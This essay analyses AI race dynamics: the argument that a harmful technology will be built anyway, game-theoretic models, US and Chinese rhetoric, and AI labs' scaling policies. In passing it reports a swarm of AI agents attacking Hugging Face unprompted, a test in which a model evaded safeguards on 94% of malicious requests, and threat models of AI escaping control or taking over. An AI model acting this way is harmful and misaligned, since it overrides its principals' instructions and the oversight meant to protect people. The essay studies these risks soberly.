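# Race dynamics in AI: the argument that a harmful technology will be built anyway

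## The argument that the harm will happen anyway

Race dynamics in artificial intelligence (AI) are the pressure on competing developers to go faster, or to take less care, because their rivals might. The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with governments behind them, chiefly those of the United States and China. Many who feel this pressure also think the technology could do enormous harm. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several competing firms voiced their support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They start from the obvious obstacle that each firm may reason that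 if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

The same reasoning applies to technologies other than AI. A company or state builds a technology whose aggregate harm (the expected harm summed over everyone it affects) is larger than the private benefit (what the builder gains). It does so because it expects somebody else to cause the harm if it doesn't. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, described the AI version to Gilson (2026) from the point of view of a laboratory: "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen."

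In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The technology will do harm, much of it to people who have no part in building it.
2. If we hold back, a rival will build it.
3. So the harm comes about whether we build or not.
4. If we build, we at least get the benefit, and we don't come second.
5. So we should build.

If step 3 is exactly true, a purely self-interested party has no reason to hold back. Whether it has a moral excuse is a separate question. Most of the disagreement is about how close step 3 is to being true and how much a party loses by coming second.

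### Harm that falls on others

Step 1 describes an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside it. The standard example is pollution. A factory that dumps its waste into a river keeps all the money it saves on treatment, while the towns downstream bear most of the damage. The owner may drink from the same river, but his share of the damage is small, so if he considers only his own accounts he will keep dumping even when the total damage is many times the saving. If twenty factories share the river, each owner can also argue that it will be filthy whatever he does. None of them then has a reason to stop first, even if all twenty would prefer a clean river to the savings.

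Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this to AI companies. They compare an AI failure to a fault in a car's brakes, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer. They expect firms to spend too little on preventing such harm because the firms don't bear its full cost. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so even a firm that expects lawsuits may give the worst cases too little weight. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, likewise compares many potential AI harms to pollution and tobacco, but adds that firms have some reason for care because they may lose users' trust if they release risky models. On catastrophic risks, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that firms keep the gains from frontier development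 but don't factor the costs into their decisions about what to release and how far to scale.

The comparison with the river fails for the worst outcomes. Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, might be a catastrophe for every party, whoever caused it. The builder's own share of the harm would then be substantial, and one would expect self-interest to partly restrain him, as conscience or regulation has to restrain the factory. The argument that the harm will happen anyway removes this motive, because a builder who will suffer whether or not he stops has no selfish reason to stop.

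### Built at all, built as soon, built as dangerously

"It will happen anyway" can mean that somebody will build the technology, that somebody will build it just as soon, or that somebody will build it in just as dangerous a form. People tend to argue for the first claim and assume the other two. Step 3 is exactly true only if all three hold.

The most familiar claim is that somebody will build the technology anyway. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently suggested AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal took the same view of a pause, although he is one of the people who could make it happen: "I don't think it's going to happen." The study suggests that treating AI development as inevitable makes legislators' work easier, because they can ignore problems they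 would otherwise have to address. The usual version about competition between countries is that China would race whatever the United States did, an argument that *counter considerations on ai arms races* attributes to advocates of racing. People who don't favour racing can have a similar worry. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence (an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work), but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on new American data centres, partly because developers could still build dangerous systems elsewhere.

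A rival who is certain to build the technology may still take longer to do it, and the value of that delay depends on how people use it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger at any moment grows with how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Under these assumptions, a year's delay allows another year of safety work before the same system arrives. If nobody uses the year, or if the danger doesn't depend on how well people have prepared, the delay only postpones the harm.

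The harm also depends on how dangerous the rival's version would be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, risk management varies highly across the leading AI companies, so it may matter a good deal which one builds the technology first. Holding back reduces the harm if the rival is more careful, even if the technology arrives on the same day, but increases it if the rival is more careless. The laboratory in Jones's example goes on to suggest that its rivals are more careless: "maybe I'm safer than the other people". That is a stronger claim than "it will happen anyway", and it needs its own evidence.

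A rival's carelessness can also depend on what other developers do. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one company cuts safety spending to gain speed, and the others cut theirs in response as they see their expected places in the race slip. A developer who joins a race because its rivals are reckless may be contributing to their recklessness.

### An accounting of the choice

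A little arithmetic shows how much depends on step 3. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published model.

Suppose a party gains b by building, and suffers a loss L from coming second if it stands aside while a rival builds. The technology does total harm H, and the party itself bears a share s of that harm. If the party holds back, another party causes a fraction r of the harm the first would have caused. This replacement fraction is 0 if nobody steps in and 1 if somebody else causes all of that harm.

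A party that builds ends up with b − sH. A party that refrains ends up with −L − srH, since it still bears its share of whatever harm the rival does. Building is the better choice for it when

b + L > s(1 − r)H

The left side is everything the party gains by going ahead. If building means coming first, this gain is the winner's advantage, or how much better off the first party to succeed is than the second. The right side is the party's own share of the harm that its restraint would prevent.

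Suppose H = 100, s = 0.2, b = 10 and L = 0, so the technology does ten times as much harm as it brings its builder in benefit. At r = 0, refraining would spare the party 20 in harm and forgo only 10 in benefit, so it refrains. At r = 0.5, refraining would spare it 10, which equals the benefit, so it is indifferent. At r = 0.9, refraining would spare it only 2, so it builds. The technology is equally harmful and equally profitable in all three cases, and only the party's belief about its rival differs.

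This is why it matters to distinguish "built at all", "built as soon" and "built as dangerously". Very roughly, r is the chance that the rival builds at all, multiplied by the fraction of the harm that remains after the delay and by the harm of the rival's version relative to one's own. If each is three-quarters, a fairly generous reading of "it will happen anyway", r is about 0.42. The party in the example should then refrain, even though it has conceded most of each claim. But if the rival is careless enough, r exceeds 1, the right-hand side becomes negative, and the party should build even if it gains nothing. Safety-minded companies that justify taking part are making a claim of this kind about r. Evidence on whether China would continue without the United States, and on what happened in the past when someone held back, is also evidence about r.

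The decision also depends on s, the share of the harm that the party itself bears. If s is 0.05, which may be closer to the position of a single company, the party builds even at r = 0, because its own part of the harm is only 5. Such a company doesn't need the argument to decide what to do, although it may use the argument to justify its decision to others. If s is 1, so that the party counts everyone's harm as its own, it builds only if r is above 0.9. When r is between 0.5 and 0.9, "someone else would do it" is therefore reason enough for a builder who bears a fifth of the harm, but not for the world as a whole. Liability and taxes are meant to raise what the builder pays. Whether racing is bad for the racer depends largely on s and H. If a catastrophe would ruin the winner too, his share is large. But a larger share discourages building only if restraint would prevent some of the harm.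 At r = 1 the harm drops out of the comparison, however large it is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a formal model of an AI race around a similar cancellation.

Governments mostly talk about L, the loss from coming second. Vice President JD Vance, as quoted by Lawfare, warned that if America paused for the sake of safety it might find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." With L = 5 in the example, the point of indifference falls from r = 0.5 to r = 0.25, so even a fairly weak belief that someone else will build the technology is enough to favor building it. (L also shrinks when a rival is unlikely to build, because there is then less chance of coming second.) *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if a state values its capability relative to its rival's, holding back without a promise that the rival will do the same reduces its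 security for as long as the rival continues.

For most technologies, L has been small. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander asks who won the electricity race or the automobile race. Some inventors got rich, but the overall balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has both. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has somewhat worse aircraft, than the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or lacks. He allows exceptions if AI systems improve themselves so fast that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight, or if careful developers need to get there before careless ones. But he thinks developers would have almost no chance of keeping control of AI that improved that suddenly. So L is large mainly where H is enormous. Alexander complains, fairly it seems, about people who treat AI as an ordinary technology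 when discussing safety and as a decisive weapon when discussing China.

### Five states and a prize

The value of r depends on what the party and its rivals expect of one another, since they are all making the same calculation, but the formula treats r as given. A small game, again with invented numbers, shows what follows from this.

Each of five states can build a technology or leave it alone. If anyone builds, every state suffers 20, builders and bystanders alike, and further builders add nothing to the damage. Total harm is therefore 100. The builders split a prize P equally. One state's result, depending on how many of the others build, is:

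| Other states that build | This state refrains | It builds, P = 30 | It builds, P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 1 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| 4 | −20 | −14 | −18 |

With a prize of 30, building is better in every row, so all five states build. Each gets 6 from the prize but suffers 20 in harm, so it ends at −14, when it would have had 0 if none had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that nobody built.

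With a prize of 10, a lone builder collects 10 and suffers 20. If the other four states hold back, the fifth therefore has no reason to build, so "nobody builds" is stable. "Everybody builds" is also stable, because once one state has built, the damage is done and the others gain by building too and taking a share of the prize. All five then end at −18. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the others restrain themselves and races only if it expects them to race. It is also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for a rabbit each if they doubt one another.

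A state has a selfish reason to race when the prize is more than 20, which is its own share of the harm rather than the total. If the prize is between 20 and 100, the states have this reason even though they destroy more than they win. The smaller prize makes the race worse, because it offsets less of the damage, but it also makes the race avoidable.

In this game, whether step 3 is true depends on which states believe it. One state's restraint prevents all of the harm if the other four also refrain (r = 0), but none of it if even one of them builds (r = 1). When P = 10, a state that is sure the others will build is right to build, which confirms the others' belief that it would.

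To work out how sure a state must be that the others will refrain, Askell and colleagues weight each outcome by the probability that the other side cooperates. Suppose that all four other states refrain with probability p, and that otherwise all four build. With P = 10, building leaves the state 10 worse off in the good case and 2 better off in the bad one, so it should refrain whenever p is above one-sixth. If the bad case is instead a single defector, whose prize the state could halve by building, the threshold is one-third. Both thresholds are low, but adding a loss L of 18 for any state that stands aside while others build raises the first to two-thirds. The game is still an assurance game, because L doesn't make building attractive when nobody else builds, but a state needs much more trust to stay out of the race. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches the same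 result for a two-sided AI race, where the fear of losing never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

So when Jones calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma and the forum post's title denies it, the disagreement may be less about strategy than about how likely and how bad a disaster would be, compared with the gains from winning. The distinction matters in practice because in an assurance game, or stag hunt, it can be enough for each side to see that the others are holding back. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows the others are holding back still gains by building, so somebody has to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. They add that single-round games probably make the problem look harder than it is, since developers who meet repeatedly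 can reward restraint and punish its absence. This helps less if progress is so fast that few rounds are left.

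## Why governments say they must race

Governments start from the general argument that a rival will build the technology anyway and that its dangers will reach their country either way. They add that advanced AI will determine which countries hold military and economic power, and that any country that comes second will also have to live on the winner's terms. They conclude that restraint would weaken their country's position without protecting anyone.

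Americans outside the administration made much of this case first. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, including one titled "The free world must prevail". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that essay among the works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to be well ahead for safety, since a country with a large lead can use some of it to take precautions. Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as very capable people.

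By July 2025, racing was official US policy. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its first paragraph compares this to the space race.

### What winning is supposed to bring

According to the Action Plan, the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The day after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down, and he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI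 race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, and suggested that the American defence budget wouldn't protect the country.

None of these remarks explains how a lead in AI would make a large army irrelevant. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, explains more. Anthropic expects governments to be able to deploy a new capability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, within weeks. It also expects leading AI models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in other technologies. It gives the example of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese state could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

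Rendall and colleagues describe a more drastic worry among some analysts, that AI might neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks a country could defeat such schemes with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

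The size of the loss also depends on how much AI speeds up everything else. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a country two years behind would be twenty years behind by ordinary standards, and Scott Alexander's comparison with somewhat worse aircraft would no longer fit. Sceptics reply that procurement and production slow down even brilliant inventions. Bessent's claim about "no day after tomorrow" depends on something like the faster forecast, which also makes the warnings about AI more believable. Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". AI could be powerful enough to settle who runs the world and still be easy to control, but anyone who assumes it will be easy to control needs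 to argue for that.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. This is a weaker premise than Trump's or Bessent's. If there is no finish line, a country that pauses for six months may fall behind for a while and then recover. Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion, because it expects a lead to compound as AI models increasingly help to build their successors.

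### What the rival is supposed to do

"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent says in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on 15 September because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier he had made the broader claim to CNN that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). He also said that day that AI needed "some guardrails", so he presumably thinks the United States could adopt some rules without losing its edge.

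Vice President JD Vance was less sure at first. His remark about "P.R.C.-mediated A.I." comes from *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. In it, Vance asked whether China would keep going if America paused. By September 2026 he no longer had that doubt. "We know that the Chinese are engaged in this long-term AI race", he told reporters, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*.

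China is competing now, but it may not continue alone. Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that Chinese military strategists hope to overtake the American armed forces by building AI into their own. NDTV cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei that ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, the month of Amodei's appeal. The big American developers launched or updated at least ten that same month. All of this happened while the Americans were racing too, so it doesn't show what China would do if they stopped.

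Some of the evidence Americans cite to show that China is a dangerous competitor weakens the claim that it would build the technology regardless. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close to American ones partly because they use smuggled American chips and overseas data centres, and partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. On the day of Bessent's speech, according to Bloomberg, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models. If these accounts are right, China's progress depends partly on America's. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their Chinese rivals would have nothing better to copy. Those rivals have talented researchers and would surely continue on their own, but more slowly.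 The replacement fraction in the earlier formula would then be below 1, unless the Chinese versions were more dangerous by enough to offset the delay.

Johnson ruled out a moratorium, but in the same remarks he said that AI companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the heads of the AI companies that they could agree not to build superintelligence. Yet China would gain as much ground from a voluntary American slowdown as from a compulsory one. Either Johnson and Sacks don't expect the companies to slow down, or their real objection is to government control, which is a different argument from the one about China.

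### Dangers that arrive either way

Officials give the least attention to the claim that AI's dangers would reach America wherever they began, although the argument depends on it. If the dangers stayed where they began, a country could stay out of the race and let its rival suffer the consequences of its own recklessness. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing the rivalry, argues that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing to get ahead endangers every other state, and that a state that builds and controls a very capable system still threatens the survival of its peers. A state that stands aside is therefore in trouble whether its rival fails or succeeds.

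Bessent mostly talks about the second possibility. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September he told a congressional committee, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. His argument assumes that whoever builds the technology will be able to control it. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence that escaped its makers might itself end up ruling, and they call any analysis that ignores this "drastically incomplete".

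There is a reasonable case that the United States would build advanced AI more carefully than China. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Chinese laboratories also often release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone remove any safeguards they have. This evidence mainly concerns misuse by criminals or terrorists. It shows much less about which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence, because developers may not understand a model even if it refuses to help with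 a bioweapon.

Being second also carries dangers unrelated to accidents. Anthropic's main fear about a Chinese lead is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and some of those people may refuse. AI could do the watching instead. Anthropic points to facial recognition and communications surveillance in Xinjiang as an early example, and expects more capable models to make such methods cheaper and easier to export.

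Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and acted against distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies time to set rules for the technology. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese systems are spreading through poorer countries, and Chinese hackers have got further into critical infrastructure. Anthropic thinks a race this close would also damage safety, because companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would be afraid to regulate. It concludes that democracies should lengthen their lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in these policies, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

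The weak point in this argument is that a lead improves safety only if America uses the time it gains. Amodei would use it. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he thinks American companies can slow down by about as much as they lead, but that Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed any further. Trump wants to keep the lead. If America is never willing to give up some of its lead, it gets the speed of the race without the safety that was supposed to justify it. Anthropic's two scenarios include neither a catastrophe caused by a leading American laboratory nor an agreement between the two countries to hold back.

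### The argument as it looks from Beijing

In a brief reply to Amodei, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development for everyone's benefit. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* records that the question put to Guo mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, so he was answering an accusation as well as a proposal to slow down. He neither accepted nor rejected a mutual slowdown, and he didn't say that China must win.

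NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank called the Centre for China and Globalisation, accused Washington of turning AI into a weapon and promised that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He said this is why China is so committed to advancing its own AI leadership. Gao isn't a government official, but he treats "dominance", the Action Plan's word for the American goal, as a reason for China to build faster.

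Experts who spoke to Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, saw little difference between the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse, believing that both groups want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications specialist, suspected that American firms were nervous about how fast Chinese models were improving: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans were judging others by themselves when they assumed that any country that got ahead would push them down.

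American proposals give this reading some support. Amodei called for a slowdown along with tighter restrictions on the chips China can buy, and Anthropic argues in its paper that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. From Beijing's perspective, the United States is offering to slow down once China is too far behind to benefit. An American who sincerely fears losing control of AI might make the same offer, because he also fears what China would do while the United States was being careful. A Chinese official cannot easily distinguish him from an American who only wants to stay ahead.

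### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this trap a security dilemma. The steps that one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, and the other responds in kind. Both can end up more heavily armed and more frightened even though neither wanted a fight. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can build forts without alarming its neighbour if the forts can't be used to invade. But if its only means of defence is an army that could also invade, the neighbour has reason to worry even if the state means well.

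AI looks bad on both counts. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. They add that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that measurements of them are often wrong. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for hackers. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, and reports that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared the same model to an automatic Gatling gun and said China was still sharpening its swords.

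A frightened state can also misread its rival by forgetting how much it frightens that rival. As an invented example, suppose America thinks there is a 30% chance that China wants to dominate and a 70% chance that it only wants to be safe. America then sees China building enormous data centres, which a China that wanted to dominate would do with 90% probability. If America remembers that a China that only wanted safety might also build them out of fear, with 60% probability, its estimate that China wants to dominate rises from 30% to 39%. If America assumes that such a China would have nothing to fear, and so would build them with only 10% probability, the estimate rises to 79%. China can make the same mistake about American data centres.

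The main objection to the national case is that believing in a race helps to create one, as in the five-state game with the smaller prize. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the motive for an American superintelligence project depends on assuming that America's adversaries are racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on such a race, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, China could refuse to pause partly because Washington acted on Bessent's certainty that it would refuse. American hawks can in turn quote Gao's speech to support their own case.

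Defenders of racing reply that a government can't be sure of another government's intentions, and that good intentions may not last because leaders and their opportunities change. If a wrong guess could mean subjection, it seems prudent to plan for the worst. AI makes this harder because a secret advance may leave little visible evidence. Amodei wants a global agreement but, in Kumari's account, thinks it would need either strong verification or terms limited enough that a country couldn't gain an overwhelming military advantage by cheating. He thinks a broad agreement to slow development would be much harder because the temptation to break it could be enormous.

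The strength of this reply depends on the worst case. In the same game, a state that refrains can end at −20, while one that builds can do no worse than −18. A state that looks only at the worst outcome therefore builds, which protects it from an extra loss of 2 but gives up any chance of the outcome in which nobody loses anything. If refraining also brings a loss of 18 from coming second, its worst outcome is −38, and building protects the state from an extra loss of 20. Planning for the worst then makes more sense, although it still rules out the best result.

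The national case for racing tends to assume that China will be as hostile as it might be, but that American AI will be about as controllable as its developers hope. A government that plans for the worst should also consider the worst about its own project. If it does, racing no longer looks like the cautious choice, unless a rival would cause the same catastrophe just as soon. Uncertainty about China is a good reason for the United States to stay able to race, by protecting its research and knowing what Chinese laboratories are doing. Whether it is also a reason to go as fast as possible depends on how quickly the United States could respond if it had misjudged China, and a large lead gives it more time to do so.

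## Why safety-minded companies say they must take part

Some companies building advanced AI agree that it could be catastrophic, and give this as a reason for building it themselves. They expect powerful AI to arrive whatever they do, and they argue that if careful developers stay out, careless ones will have the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given roughly this reason for existing.

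Even if the technology would be built anyway, it follows at most that a company does no harm by joining. To do good, the company has to build more safely than whoever would have taken its place, or make the other companies safer by taking part.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen, he thought, it would be better if Google didn't get there first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI, which both men had helped to found. OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have much influence over AGI's effects on society. It also promised to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first, though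 OpenAI would judge which projects were careful enough. The promise fits the argument, since one careful company has no safety reason to race another.

In 2021 Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Both companies were founded on the argument that a careful developer should be at the frontier, and they are now each other's main rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought a new company could help by doing these three things well, which would make its own models safer, and he hoped it would also start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

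Amodei gives hiring as an example. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Published safety methods and risk analyses are supposed to spread in a similar way. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and it would be hard for an outsider to check.

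Amodei says the race to the top means setting an example, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. A company could set an example from third place, but he thinks the example is more powerful if the company leads, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore has a safety reason to pursue the lead, even though doing so makes everyone go faster.

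### Amodei's change of position

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He argued that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If one company didn't build powerful AI, he wrote, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. Anthropic's case for existing also depends on the claim that it will build the technology more safely than others would.

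He did see room for a slight slowdown if the United States and its allies held autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then used that lead to build more carefully. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he had suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on making its systems safe. In the same interview he called the worry that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He told people who wanted a pause that they first needed to produce compelling evidence of danger, which he didn't think anyone had done yet.

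Over 2026 Amodei called for progressively stronger regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified outsiders should test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and that the government should be able to block the release of any model that failed. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. A binding rule appeals to a company that thinks it can't slow down alone because, as Amodei had told ChinaTalk, a law also applies to OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

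Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. His second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

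Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter asked for one. The models of the time were too weak to act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them about how a dangerous system behaves. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes that spending an extra year or two learning how to control AI would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

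In the November sequel, he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and says Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei's limit on slowing down is that American companies shouldn't slow by more than their lead over Chinese projects. This caps the total delay, however the companies spread it out. If the lead were twelve months, for example, and the Americans stopped completely, the Chinese would catch up in twelve months. If the Americans went at half speed, the Chinese would take twenty-four months to catch up, but the Americans would make twelve months' worth of progress in that time. In both cases, the Americans would gain twelve months for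 safety work.

The year or two that Amodei wants would therefore use up nearly all of the lead in the hopeful scenario of Anthropic's *2028* paper, and America doesn't have that lead yet. Kumari cites a Fortune report that American companies are months ahead. If that is right, the current lead would allow only months. She adds that Amodei expects his proposed restrictions to widen the lead over the next three to five years. He fears a disastrous swarm within one year, before most of that widening would happen.

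If Chinese companies depend partly on copying American models, they would also slow down when American companies did. A twelve-month American lead would then allow more than twelve months of delay.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted the value of a lead for other reasons in comments on the January essay. In principle, he thought, the democracies could match their adversaries' computing power on capabilities and devote the rest of their own to safety. But once AI systems do most of the research, progress may be so fast that cutting the computing power behind it to a fifth or a tenth would delay it only briefly. He also considers the companies' security too weak to stop the most capable thieves from stealing their best models, and a lead means little if a rival country can copy the leader's model.

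Somebody would also have to measure the lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that one country can have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, and that the order can change with the next release. A company that follows Amodei's reasoning about China and can't tell whether its country is four months ahead or fourteen will tend to assume four.

A single company can't use its country's whole lead over China to slow down. If Anthropic slowed by a year on its own, OpenAI would pass it long before any Chinese laboratory did. So Amodei wants companies in the democracies to slow down together, and says that some ways of doing so would need the government's help to be legal.

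### Rivals' conduct in written policy

Both companies' safety policies include provisions about their rivals. As Amodei told ChinaTalk, no law required AI companies to adopt such policies, and the companies differ in how closely they follow them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set the safeguards Anthropic needed according to how capable its models were. If a model became too capable for the existing safeguards, Anthropic promised to pause until they had caught up. This commitment did not depend on rivals promising the same. But under a footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge how dangerous the overall situation was and press the US government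 to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's coverage that month, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A footnote in the old version let Anthropic relax its rules if a rival was being reckless, but by Semafor's account it can now carry on just because a rival is close, even if that rival is careful.

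The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

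These conditions constrain OpenAI somewhat, because it can't relax its rules until a rival actually releases a system. But it may not take much to stay more careful than a careless rival. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a rival released a system at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be the more careful of the two. Other companies with the same clause could follow. Like the factory owners who shared a river, each might honestly judge that its own adjustment added little to the overall risk.

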